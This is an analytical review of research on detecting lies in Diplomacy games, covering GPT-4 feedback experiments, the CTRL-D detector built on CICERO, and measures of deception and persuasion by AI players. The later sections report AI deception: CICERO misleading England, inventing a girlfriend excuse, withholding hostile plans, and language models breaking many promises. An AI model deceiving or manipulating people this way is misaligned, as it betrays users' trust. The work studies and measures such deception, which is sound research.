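The two kinds of commenter also had different instructions. The models were told to make observations that would help GPT-3 find missed lies or remove false alarms. The experts were told to give feedback, and their printed instructions didn't mention missed lies. The four sample replies in those instructions, such as "This is correct logic", judged GPT-3's reasoning, and none pointed to another lie. Two of the samples don't match the conversations printed above them. One discusses a "message 14" from Russia, but the conversation has only two messages, both from France.

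The experts mostly commented on GPT-3's false alarms, as expected from those samples, while GPT-4 often proposed additional lies. In GPT-4's final instructions, the researchers then asked which messages it "still" thought were lies. An expert who wrote only that GPT-3's reasoning was wrong gave the model a reason to drop an accusation but no new message to consider. I suspect the experts would have looked better if the researchers had asked them directly which lies GPT-3 missed.

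The cost difference is clearer. Each expert took about four hours and earned $100, while GPT-4's comments on all 102 conversations cost $7.59.

### How solid is the 39% gain?

The researchers also tested why the comments helped. When they replaced the comments with the words "No feedback", GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3's first answers. When they gave it comments written about other conversations, its performance dropped. So the gain didn't come simply from asking again or from adding more text to the prompt. A second round of comments and revisions brought no further improvement.

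Writing comments on GPT-3's answer gave GPT-4 an extra chance to examine each conversation at length before answering. The researchers didn't compare this with having GPT-4 alone write a similar analysis first, or answer several times and keep the messages it flagged most often. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether it matters that the comments were about GPT-3's answer.

The paper's error bars come from running the last stage five times. Each run used the same GPT-3 answers and comments, so the bars measure how much GPT-4's final decision varied. They don't measure how much the result would change with new comments or in another game.

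That second kind of uncertainty is probably much larger. Every conversation involved the same player. If this player had an unusual way of lying, or negotiated with one especially dishonest neighbour, that could have affected a large share of the test. The researchers also chose this player based on the game's result, which nobody knows while the messages are being written. An improvement of about nine lies in such a sample is encouraging, but I wouldn't expect the 39% figure to hold in other games.

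### Could a model have seen the answers?

The corpus has been public since 2020, and companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text. The University of Maryland's page links to the files and shows one complete conversation with the sender's label for every message. A model trained on such pages might reproduce some memorized labels instead of identifying lies from the text.

GPT-4 clearly hadn't memorised most of the lies, or it would have scored far above 22. It might still have remembered a few, and the paper doesn't report a check for this. With only about 45 lies in the test, remembering five would make a noticeable difference.

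Contamination could be a bigger problem for newer models, because their training data may include the corpus, the papers that quote it and later discussions of the same examples. Even without the labels, a model that recognised a game and had learned who eventually attacked whom could rate the attacker's messages as suspicious from the first season.

Asking a model to continue a conversation from the corpus could show that it had memorized the text word for word, but a failure wouldn't prove that the model had never seen it. Changing the countries' names wouldn't help much, since the rest of the wording would stay the same. The safest test would use new games whose messages and labels had never been online.

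### What is known about current models?

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and most later work on this corpus has not used stronger models. The detector in *PU-Lie*, from 2025, uses BERT, a 2018 model. The newest language model with a published score on these messages seems to be Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When Wongkamjan and colleagues asked it directly which messages were deceptive, it flagged nearly half of them.

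Researchers have tested current models on deception in other games. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simplified games of Avalon with three good players and two evil ones. A detector took the place of one good player and had to name both evil players among the other four by the end of the game. Guessing at random would identify both in one game out of six, or about four of the 25 test games.

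| Model | Games in which it named both evil players (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

All four did far better than chance, but this doesn't show how they would do on the Diplomacy messages. Language models wrote nearly all of the Avalon dialogue, following tactics assigned to each player, such as "half-truths" or "reverse accusations". The detector also had access to the number of evil players (exactly two) and to which teams' missions had failed. A Diplomacy detector has no fixed number of liars to look for and has to identify individual lies.

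Another use of language models in Diplomacy is tracking promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) used GPT-4o to identify and classify an AI player's promises, as part of a system that measured how often the player broke them rather than how often it lied.

Some of GPT-3's mistakes came from misreading the board or the orders, and a better model could avoid them with the same prompt. Other difficulties come from information missing from the prompt. No model can check France's story about Germany's offer without Germany's side of the conversation. The 2023 scores don't show how many of the missed lies were of each kind, so they are a poor guide to what a current model would catch.

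## Can a game-playing program tell when an offer is too good to be true?

A game-playing program sometimes seems to help. A detector called CTRL-D uses CICERO's estimates to calculate what each side would gain or lose if an offer were false. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it in 2025 on 1,000 messages from the 2020 corpus. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, a far better rate than players or earlier classifiers had managed. But it missed 61 of the 80 lies. It's also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from CICERO, because the researchers didn't test the same classifier without CICERO's estimates.

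The name is short for "counterfactual RL against deception". RL is reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn which choices work well. CICERO learned its value function this way. "Counterfactual" refers to comparing the results of orders that players might give but haven't yet. Unlike the score gap, the value function accounts for where the armies are and what they are about to do.

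### From a message to a set of orders

In the paper's main example, Austria writes to its ally Italy, "Help, Turkey will definitely attack me in Serbia, please support hold!" Austria actually wants to attack Trieste, where Italy has an army.

The value function takes orders as input, not English, so CTRL-D first translates the message. It converts the sentence into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a kind of diagram of who does what to whom. The top level shows Austria making a proposal, the second shows Italy giving support, and the third shows an Austrian unit holding in Serbia. A second step turns the diagram into a form with fields for countries, units, places and actions. Austria didn't name the Italian unit that should help, so the fields for that unit stay blank.

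Wongkamjan and colleagues had already used AMR in their 2024 study of CICERO to separate talk about tactics from other conversation. For CTRL-D, the important messages are those in which one player asks another to give a particular order, unlike "You are a terrific ally," which contains no order to translate.

### Bait, Switch and Edge

Once it has the proposed orders, CTRL-D calculates three differences:

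Bait = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ)

Switch = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

Edge = *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

The symbols mean the following:

- *i* is the player who receives the offer, and *j* is the player who makes it.
- *â*ᵢ is what *j* asks *i* to do, and *â*ⱼ is what *j* promises to do in return.
- *a*ᵢ is what *i* would otherwise have done. CTRL-D gets this from CICERO's policy, the part of the program that chooses orders.
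- *a*ⱼ is what *j* might do instead of keeping the promise.
- *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are CICERO's estimates of how well *i* and *j* will do from the current position if the players give those orders. The estimates also depend on the other five countries' orders, which the formulas leave out.

Bait is how much the receiver gains by accepting an honest offer. Switch is how much the receiver loses if they accept and the sender breaks the promise. Edge is how much a sender who is going to break the promise gains if the receiver accepts the offer.

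One example is England's offer to support Germany in Burgundy, which would free Germany's Munich army to go to Tyrolia. Suppose England could instead use its Belgian army to take Holland, a German supply centre with no unit in it. The values below are invented.

| Germany's Munich army | England's Belgian army | Value to Germany | Value to England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Tyrolia | Supports Burgundy | 0.24 | not used |
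| Supports Burgundy | Supports Burgundy | 0.20 | not used |
| Goes to Tyrolia | Takes Holland | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Supports Burgundy | Takes Holland | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Bait = 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04

Switch = 0.24 − 0.11 = 0.13

Edge = 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.04

All three are positive, so the offer is attractive, dangerous to believe and useful to a dishonest England. But the formulas don't use England's value in the first row, where both players keep their agreement. If that value were 0.19, England would gain 0.03 by breaking its promise. If it were 0.25, perhaps because England needed Germany's help against France, England would lose 0.03. Bait, Switch and Edge would be the same in both cases, although England would have a reason to lie only in the first.

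The choice of *a*ⱼ may reflect some of that information, if CTRL-D picks the order England is most likely to prefer. The paper doesn't explain how CTRL-D picks this order.

An honest offer can easily make all three numbers positive too. Good deals benefit the receiver, and relying on an ally's support is always risky. In the paper's example of Austria and Italy, Bait is 0.054, Switch is 0.102 and Edge is 0.011, so Austria's lie would hurt Italy far more than Italy's trust would benefit Austria.

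### Adding the words

The classifier takes the three numbers and 768 more that BERT produces from the message. A small neural network with three layers combines all 771 into a probability that the message is a lie.

The researchers trained the network on 1,844 messages from the 2020 corpus. Experts had translated 344 of these into logical form by hand, including 59 lies but only 28 proposals. The researchers translated the other 1,500 automatically. The 1,000 test messages came from the rest of the corpus.

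### Nineteen right out of twenty

For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to Llama 3.1-8B in two versions. In Direct Judgment, Llama received the conversation, the board and CICERO's predicted orders for the sender, and had to answer "truthful" or "deceptive". In Alignment Judgment, it checked the predicted orders against the sender's messages one by one. A message counted as deceptive if at least as many orders conflicted with it as agreed with it.

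The precision and recall figures below are published, and the counts follow from them.

| Detector | Messages flagged | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D, with some translations corrected by hand | 25 | 24 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| CTRL-D, with RoBERTa in place of BERT | 43 | 33 | 10 | 0.767 | 0.413 |
| Llama, Direct Judgment | 455 | 43 | 412 | 0.095 | 0.551 |
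| Llama, Alignment Judgment | 34 | 5 | 29 | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Llama, given Bait, Switch and Edge | about 570 | 46 | about 520 | 0.081 | 0.575 |

CTRL-D has a lie F1 of 38 and a macro F1 of about 67, calculated from its counts. The detector in *PU-Lie* has a macro F1 of 60. Players caught about the same share of lies as CTRL-D in the 2020 test messages, but only a quarter of their accusations were right.

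The 95% precision is uncertain because it is based on only 20 flags. If the flags were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 76% to 99% for precision and about 16% to 34% for recall. Even the lower end of the precision interval is three times the players' score, so chance variation in which messages were flagged can't explain the difference, though a flaw in the test still could.

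Llama did little better than guessing. Flagging 455 messages at random would have caught about 36 lies, and Llama caught 43. (Its published recall fits a total of 78 lies better than 80, so a couple may be missing from its results.) With Bait, Switch and Edge added to the prompt, Llama flagged even more messages, and its precision fell to about the base rate.

One of its mistakes shows the problem with relying on predicted orders. France truthfully wrote that it was supporting a move from the Tyrrhenian Sea to the Western Mediterranean. CICERO predicted that France's army in Munich would stay there. Llama misinterpreted this as an attack on Germany and flagged France as contradicting itself.

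Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to detect lies, but they tested only one, a small Llama model from 2024. The comparison was also uneven, because CTRL-D had learned from over 1,800 labelled messages, while Llama had only instructions. The paper calls Llama "fine-tuned" (given extra training for the task) at one point, but their project page describes it as zero-shot (given no examples).

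Wongkamjan and colleagues reported the same main scores in their first version of February 2025 and the version published that summer, but described them differently. In the first version, they said they aimed to maximise recall, and later called the recall low. In the published version, they dropped that goal and called the recall, still 0.238, good. The first version also gave the precision of the 2020 LSTM as 0.104 in the text but 0.263 in the table, and the published version keeps only 0.263.

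### Does the accuracy come from CICERO?

The researchers write on a University of Maryland project page that information about what a sender has to gain "dramatically improves" lie detection. To show this, they would need to train the same classifier with and without the three values. The paper has no such test, so most of the improvement could come from BERT.

An appendix tests the values without the text, using two simple rules. One flagged a message if Bait, Switch and Edge were all above certain thresholds, and only 14% of its flags were right. The other used a weighted sum of the three values, and 25% of its flags were right. These tests seem to have used fewer messages, since the published recall figures (0.429 and 0.214) can't come from 80 lies but would fit 14 or 28. Still, the results suggest the values are weak evidence by themselves.

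The text matters. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa while keeping the three values the same raised the number of lies caught from 19 to 33.

The best evidence that the values matter too comes from correcting the translations. CTRL-D had missed 61 lies. In 41 of them, it had found no proposed orders, and in the other 20 it had translated the orders wrongly. When the researchers corrected those 20 translations by hand, CTRL-D caught five of the lies. The wording of the messages hadn't changed, so the new values must have made the difference.

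This overstates what a better translator would achieve, though, because the researchers corrected the translations only of lies that the detector had missed. Correcting the translations of truthful messages as well might have produced new false alarms.

None of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed had a correct translation, so it must have caught every lie whose orders it had translated correctly. Yet when the researchers corrected the translations for 20 more lies, it caught only a quarter of them. This may be because it recognised many of the original 19 from their wording and didn't depend much on the values.

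That would be a concern if messages from the same game were in both the training and test data. Peskov and colleagues kept each game's messages together when they split the data, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't mention doing so. A lie can take two messages, as Russia's false plan for Warsaw and Galicia did. If one were in the training data and the other in the test data, a classifier could catch the test message because it resembled the one it had trained on. It could also learn the habits of one prolific liar.

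The number of lies in the test is also puzzling. The paper describes the 1,000 messages as a sample from the rest of the corpus "without any further selection". About 5% of the remaining messages were lies, so a random sample should have had about 50, and 80 would be extremely unlikely. In the two test games from 2020, 8.4% of messages were lies, which would give about 84 in 1,000, so the researchers may have taken the test messages from those games. Even then, some of the training messages could have come from the same two games.

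The paper also doesn't report the cut-off at which CTRL-D flags a message or how the researchers chose it. Scores at several cut-offs would show whether CTRL-D separates lies from truths better than other detectors or just uses a stricter cut-off. But its 95% precision is so far above earlier results that a stricter cut-off alone seems unlikely to explain it.

### Most lies contain no offer

The value function can assess a lie only if the message proposes orders. The researchers sorted the 842 lies by keyword, which gives a rough idea of how many might propose orders. They checked for words about moves first, then trust, then uncertainty, then excuses.

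| Category | Keywords | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 |
| Other | none of these | 459 |

By this count, about a third of lies mention moves, but the true share could be higher or lower. One lie in the "withheld information" group makes a false claim about orders, warning another player that the sender is covering Marseilles, Paris and Belgium. However, the message begins "Not sure what your plan is" and contains none of the words for moves. Conversely, a message can mention a move without asking the receiver to do anything.

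Many of the remaining lies give a program little to assess. "I can settle for survival. Deal." is a lie about what the sender wants from the whole game, and "Hmm I thought it was something else" could be about almost anything. According to the first version of the paper, none of the 41 missed lies without proposed orders were in the "deceptive moves" group.

The published version adds a result for messages that explicitly propose moves, with a precision of 0.868 and a recall of 0.413. These numbers don't seem to come from such messages alone, so it's unclear whether they show that CTRL-D does better on the lies it was designed for. They correspond to catching 33 of 80 lies, with five false alarms. At least 41 of the original 80 lies had no proposed orders, so a test limited to proposals should have included at most 39. The researchers may have used a new sample, but the paper doesn't explain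 the difference.

### A reason to betray is not a lie

CTRL-D's one false alarm was an honest message from Germany to Russia. Germany said that Austria had asked for help pressuring Warsaw and that it didn't intend to give any. It suggested a way for Russia to attack Galicia and promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet out of the way. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word.

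Any detector that relies on motives will make mistakes like this. Allies in Diplomacy often could hurt each other but choose not to, because they expect to need each other later or value their reputation. If a warning had led Russia to reject this offer, Russia would have lost an honest partner and some useful information about Austria.

CICERO's estimates may also differ from what human players think an order is worth. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes experienced players' reactions to Diplodocus, a related program that plays Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people would consider vital to defend and pushed into others that were easier to hold. If CICERO plays similarly, the *a*ᵢ in the formulas may be something a human receiver would never have done, and Bait and Edge would compare the offer with the wrong alternative. A human liar may also be pursuing a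 gain to which CICERO assigns little or no value.

### A second test on new games

The researchers also ran CTRL-D on messages from a much larger collection that Meta gave them. The collection has 40,000 games from the website webDiplomacy and 13 million messages from people and CICERO. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages they tested, and reviewers judged 72.7% of those flags correct. Llama's Alignment Judgment flagged 6.6%, and reviewers judged 28.2% of those flags correct. Llama's Direct Judgment flagged 41.3%, too many to check.

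Because these players hadn't labelled their lies, the reviewers compared what senders had promised with the orders they gave. The 72.7% figure therefore measures broken commitments, not lies.

The fall from 95% to 73% may therefore have happened because CTRL-D benefited from familiar players in the first test, or because the second test measured something different. The paper doesn't report how many flagged messages the reviewers checked. A precision of 0.727 could mean 8 out of 11 or 80 out of 110, and the larger sample would justify much more confidence. Nobody checked the messages that CTRL-D didn't flag, so its recall is unknown.

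Knowing how often players break their promises in general would also help in judging the 73% figure. If they broke half of them, 73% would be a modest improvement. The usual rate is probably lower, since only 28% of the messages that Alignment Judgment flagged involved a broken promise. Overall, this test makes it more likely that CTRL-D works beyond the 2020 corpus, though not as well as its first score suggests.

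The two methods made different mistakes. CTRL-D caught a lie in which Russia asked Austria to leave Serbia in return for later moves, which Llama missed. Llama caught Germany's false promise about its armies in Kiel and Munich, which CTRL-D missed because it mistranslated the orders.

### Would the warnings help a player?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work as part of a programme on "friction", which means getting people to stop and think before they trust what they are told. A warning is meant to make a player look at an offer again before sending their orders.

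Players in the 2020 corpus received an average of about 206 messages per game. At the rates in the first test, CTRL-D would give a player about four warnings per game, nearly all of them correct, and miss about a dozen lies. Llama's Direct Judgment would give about 94 warnings, nine of them correct. Most people would soon ignore warnings on almost half their messages, so CTRL-D is more useful.

The BERT version may be too cautious, however. The RoBERTa version would give about nine warnings per game, about seven of them correct. It flagged 23 more messages in the test than the BERT version did, and 14 of those were lies. These extra warnings would be worthwhile if believing a lie did at least two-thirds as much harm as doubting a truth. In Diplomacy, believing a lie will often do more harm than that, and a wrong warning does little harm if it only asks the player to think again.

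Players could also read too much into the absence of a warning. In the test, 8% of all messages were lies, and so were 6.2% of the messages that CTRL-D didn't flag. A player who assumed unflagged offers were safe could do worse than one with no detector. According to a University of Maryland summary, Chenglei Si and colleagues found a similar danger in a 2024 fact-checking experiment. When a language model was wrong, people relied too heavily on its explanations and did worse than they would have without it.

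No test of lie warnings in live games seems to have been published, although the University of Maryland's *ALLAN* project was set up to train and evaluate AI tools that identify deception in Diplomacy. Wongkamjan and colleagues list the lack of such a test as a limitation of their study. The closest study is *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), by Feng Gu and colleagues. In a dozen games, they gave novices and experienced players advice from CICERO about what orders to give and what messages to send. Some of the advice helped novices compete with experienced players, and just reading it could help even when players didn't follow it. Players would plausibly pay attention to warnings too, but advice about a good move is easier to use than advice about whom to distrust.

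Senders would probably adapt as well. The liars in the 2020 corpus were trying to fool people and didn't know about CTRL-D. A player who knew that an opponent had it could write "I've got your back this turn" instead of promising support in Burgundy, which would leave CTRL-D with no specific orders to evaluate. A careful opponent might get suspicious, though, and ask which army was coming.

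## What have these corpora shown about deception and persuasion by AI players?

CICERO sometimes misled the people it played against, but the best available count suggests that it broke its word no more often than they did. In 24 games that mixed people with CICERO, people's suggestions were more likely than CICERO's to change what another player did. In a separate test, general-purpose language models broke between a third and a half of their promises. None of these figures measures the same thing as the 2020 corpus, which recorded the lies that senders marked. Whether CICERO lied at all is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what counts as lying.

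### How Meta handled the lies in CICERO's training data

CICERO has a planner, which predicts everyone's orders and chooses CICERO's own, and a language model, which writes the messages. Meta trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. The planner controls the language model by giving it a set of planned orders for CICERO and the player it is writing to, and the language model writes a message to fit them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls this set of orders an intent.

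To learn this, the model needed messages paired with intents, but the old games contained only messages and final orders. Using the final orders as the intents would have trained the model on players' lies. For example, if England promised to support Germany in Burgundy but sent its Belgian army elsewhere, the pair would have taught the model to promise support while planning something else.

The researchers therefore trained another model to work out from a conversation which orders the players seemed to be agreeing on. They trained it only on turns in which players appeared to have kept their word. To find those turns, they estimated how likely it was that somebody would complain at the start of the next one:

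lie score = max over pairs (*i*, *j*) of Σ P(*i* sends *m* to *j* | the turn's messages and the new position)

The sum is over a set of messages *m* such as "you lied to me last turn", and the probabilities come from an early version of the dialogue model. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

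Bakhtin and colleagues call this a "zero-shot lie detector", meaning that it had no labelled lies to learn from. It detects something closer to a broken commitment that the victim would complain about. That suited the researchers, who needed to find messages that didn't match orders, whatever the reason.

The filter left lies in the language model's own training data. England's false promise would have stayed in, labeled with the intent "support Burgundy", so the model could learn how to write an honest promise. The researchers also added a line from each player, "I've entered those orders", before asking for the intent, so the conversation seemed to end in agreement. On a small test set, the orders matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. That gain came from several changes together, so it doesn't show how much the lie filter contributed.

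CICERO predicts other players' moves from their messages and from what they would gain by doing something else. It doesn't use a lie detector on the messages.

### Did CICERO lie?

Meta's team had a practical reason for wanting an honest program. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reports that honesty is more common and more useful among strong players, because reliable allies can carry out more complicated plans. In December 2022, MetaAI_Official, the account the team used to answer questions on Reddit, wrote that CICERO "may change its mind about what moves to make" but "does not intentionally lie". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a similar claim by Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's creators, that all the program's messages correspond to actions "it currently plans to take".

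The word "currently" is important here. CICERO makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. It has a preference for orders that fit its conversations, but a weak one. It chooses the order with the highest total of

estimated value + 0.003 × log(probability that a person would give this order after the same conversation)

An order that is 100 times less likely after the conversation loses only about 0.014 on CICERO's scale. In the earlier example of Austria's false offer, Italy stood to lose 0.102 by trusting Austria. A much smaller gain than that would be enough for CICERO to break an agreement it had just made.

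Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the transcripts of CICERO's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own. They give several examples:

- As France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
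- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a technical fault had stopped CICERO for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

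Changing plans could explain the second and third cases. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain the first, because CICERO had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England. That is a good reason to doubt Meta's account, but the transcript isn't enough to establish what CICERO was planning when it wrote to England. It could have dropped the German plan for one message and then returned to it. A promise to help England *if* somebody attacked also needn't match any order in the current plan. Or the message might have contradicted the plan, and the filter Bakhtin and colleagues used for such contradictions missed it. The filter caught 65% of them in a test, and Meta (2022) admitted when it announced CICERO that the program sometimes produced inconsistent messages. CICERO's stored intents from that moment would show which explanation is right.

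England was misled in any case. Park and colleagues would count a regular pattern of such promises as deceptive even if each message matched CICERO's plan when it was sent. Meta's statement could be true in its narrower sense and still give players little protection against being misled.

Meta's defence doesn't cover the girlfriend message. An intent contains only orders, so nothing in the planner could have made a claim about a phone call true or false. The language model produced the kind of excuse that a person might give. CICERO's opponents also didn't know it was a program. The researchers withheld this so that people would treat it normally, and told the players afterwards.

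CICERO's messages can mislead even when it hasn't planned a lie. One of its filters discards messages that would make its planned orders less successful. Bakhtin and colleagues added this filter because a program that always talked about its real plans could warn a player it was about to attack. The filter therefore helps CICERO keep quiet about hostile plans, which can leave an ally with a false belief.

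Park and colleagues chose striking examples from 40 games in which CICERO sent 5,277 messages. The examples establish that CICERO misled people, but only a count would show how often it did so or whether it was worse than its opponents.

### Twenty-four games with people

In their 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues provided a corpus of 24 Diplomacy games between people and the AI player CICERO. Each game had two to four people, and CICERO played the remaining countries. Across all the games, people filled 69 places and CICERO filled 99. The players sent 27,665 messages, 20,270 of them from CICERO, and most games lasted 14 turns.

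CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. The human players knew to expect a program and became good at recognising it, with their average F1 rising from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. In the 2022 games, where nobody had told the players to expect a program, no message during play suggested that anyone had noticed.

To check promises automatically, the researchers used AMR to turn messages into orders, as they later did for CTRL-D. Annotators worked through 8,878 passages. About half contained no plan for any unit, and only 598 gave all the details of an order. Most of the rest left something out, such as which army would move, because players could see that on the map. Training a program on these examples raised its score for matching the annotators' diagrams from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

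The detector then checked for promised orders that were missing from the sender's final orders. Agreeing to someone else's proposal also counted as a promise.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

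Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than CICERO. People broke about twice as many commitments per message, but CICERO wrote about twice as many messages per game, and many of them may have contained no promise. The detector found an average of 1.4 broken commitments per game by each human player and 1.3 by CICERO. Between people and CICERO, it found 63 broken commitments in one direction and 53 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of promises that each side broke would be a better comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

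The detector's mistakes also make the comparison harder. An expert who checked 4,792 messages agreed with only 20 of its 39 detections and found eight cases it had missed. In one false alarm, Italy told Turkey that it would retreat *if* it lost Serbia, and the detector classified this as a promise to move to Serbia.

If the program made such mistakes equally often on everyone's messages, about 28 of CICERO's 53 broken commitments to people would be false alarms, compared with about 21 of people's 63. The real gap would then be wider, with roughly 42 broken commitments by people and 25 by CICERO. If the program made them twice as often on people's messages as on CICERO's, the gap would almost disappear. The expert check doesn't separate CICERO's messages from people's, so we can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth. People seem to have broken commitments to CICERO at least as often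 as it broke commitments to them.

The method also misses lies about alliances, because they contain no promised move to check. For example, when CICERO proposed an alliance, the human playing Italy insincerely replied "Of course!"

### People suspected CICERO more often

Human players marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In a survey after the games, respondents agreed in 45% of their answers that human players had communicated transparently, compared with 17% for the AI players. These results are poor evidence that CICERO lied more, because it sometimes contradicted itself, and a player who reads two incompatible messages may mark the second as a lie even if it is only a mistake.

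The players weren't good at recognising lies from each other, either. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five of those were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. A random selection of 162 messages would have included about three.

People also lied to CICERO more than to each other, marking 273 messages to CICERO and 45 to other people as lies. That is 5.3% of the messages they sent to CICERO and 2.0% of those they sent to each other, so they lied to CICERO between two and three times as often. The paper reports 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference, because it divides both counts by all the messages that people sent. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought CICERO wouldn't hold a grudge. CICERO was also winning most of the games, which is another good reason to mislead it.

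### How often do other language models keep their promises?

CICERO needed special training to play Diplomacy, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes a system that lets ordinary language models play by giving them a written description of the board and a list of legal orders. The researchers tracked the promises made by four models from 2025, each playing France in eight games.

One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages and sorted them into defence (such as non-aggression pacts), neutrality, offence (joint attacks) and support for another player's units. If a message seemed to contain several promises, the researchers used only the one that GPT-4o was most confident about. A second copy compared each remaining promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it.

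The table gives the share of promises that each model broke. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are estimates based on the number of promises of each type.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% | about 46% |
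| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% | 51% |

The kinds of promises Kimi-K2 and Gemini made explain little of the difference in how often they broke them. Kimi-K2 made many more promises of joint attacks, which all four models often broke, but it would still have broken about 48% of its promises if it had made the same mix as Gemini.

The researchers call these "betrayal rates" and suggest that the models had some understanding of strategic cost, since they kept promises that were easy to keep and broke those that limited their freedom. But some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correctly written order for the right unit. In the main tests, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and the researchers note that support orders were often invalid.

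The checking is also uncertain. On 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings agreed 84% of the time. Judging by the published Cohen's kappa of 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. Because all three are the same model, they could also agree by making the same mistake, such as misreading promises about next year as promises about this turn.

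### Why these rates can't be compared with the 5% of marked lies

The figures of 5% for people, less than 1% for CICERO and about half for other language models can't be compared directly, because they have different denominators and count different things.

| Figure | Out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9%, people in the 2020 corpus | All messages | The sender marked the message as a lie |
| 4.3%, people in the 24 games | All messages | The same, with a looser definition |
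| 0.6–0.8%, CICERO | All messages | A program found a promised order that CICERO didn't give |
| 35–51%, four language models | Promises only | GPT-4o judged that the model had broken its promise |
| 5%, turns removed from CICERO's data | Turns | The researchers' cut-off for likely accusations |

The choice of denominator alone can change a rate greatly. Kimi-K2's 51% would have been about 5% of all messages if one in ten of its messages had contained a promise, and about 26% if half had.

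Even with a different denominator, the figures would still measure different things, because a sender label records what the player meant, while the other measures compare the player's words with later orders. People in the 24 games marked 318 of their messages as lies, but the detector found only 98 broken commitments by them.

The closest thing to a sender label for CICERO would be a comparison between each message and CICERO's plan at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues did this on a small scale. Two experts judged 93% of 126 unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, which leaves nine that weren't. If the filter caught 65% of such messages, as it did in a separate test, perhaps 3% of the messages CICERO sent would have contradicted its plan. This estimate is rough because the experts had chosen the situations for being interesting, and a contradiction may be a mistake rather than a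 lie. But it is a better starting point for a comparison with the 5% than any count of broken promises.

### Who changes whose orders?

Persuasion is harder to measure than a broken promise, because it requires knowing what a player would have done otherwise. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks and recorded CICERO's plans at the same point. If Germany hadn't planned to move to Sweden but did so after England suggested it, they counted England's message as successful persuasion.

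People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Person and person | 21.1% |
| CICERO and person | 10.9% |
| Person and CICERO | 8.6% |
| CICERO and CICERO | 7.0% |

This measure is more reliable than the one for broken commitments, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. People's suggestions to other people succeeded at about twice the rate of CICERO's. But CICERO sent so many messages that it probably changed more human orders in total. At these rates, about 60 of its suggestions to people worked, compared with about 35 of people's suggestions to CICERO.

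CICERO's design may also lower its persuasion success rate. It tends to suggest orders that the other player is already likely to give, and a suggestion that matches the player's original plan can't count as persuasion. If such suggestions still counted as attempts, they would make CICERO look less persuasive.

A change of plan doesn't prove that the message caused it. With only ten minutes per turn, a player might enter a rough plan and later think of the suggested move independently, or a third player might have suggested the same move. To estimate how often that happens, researchers could withhold some suggestions at random and see how many players make the move anyway.

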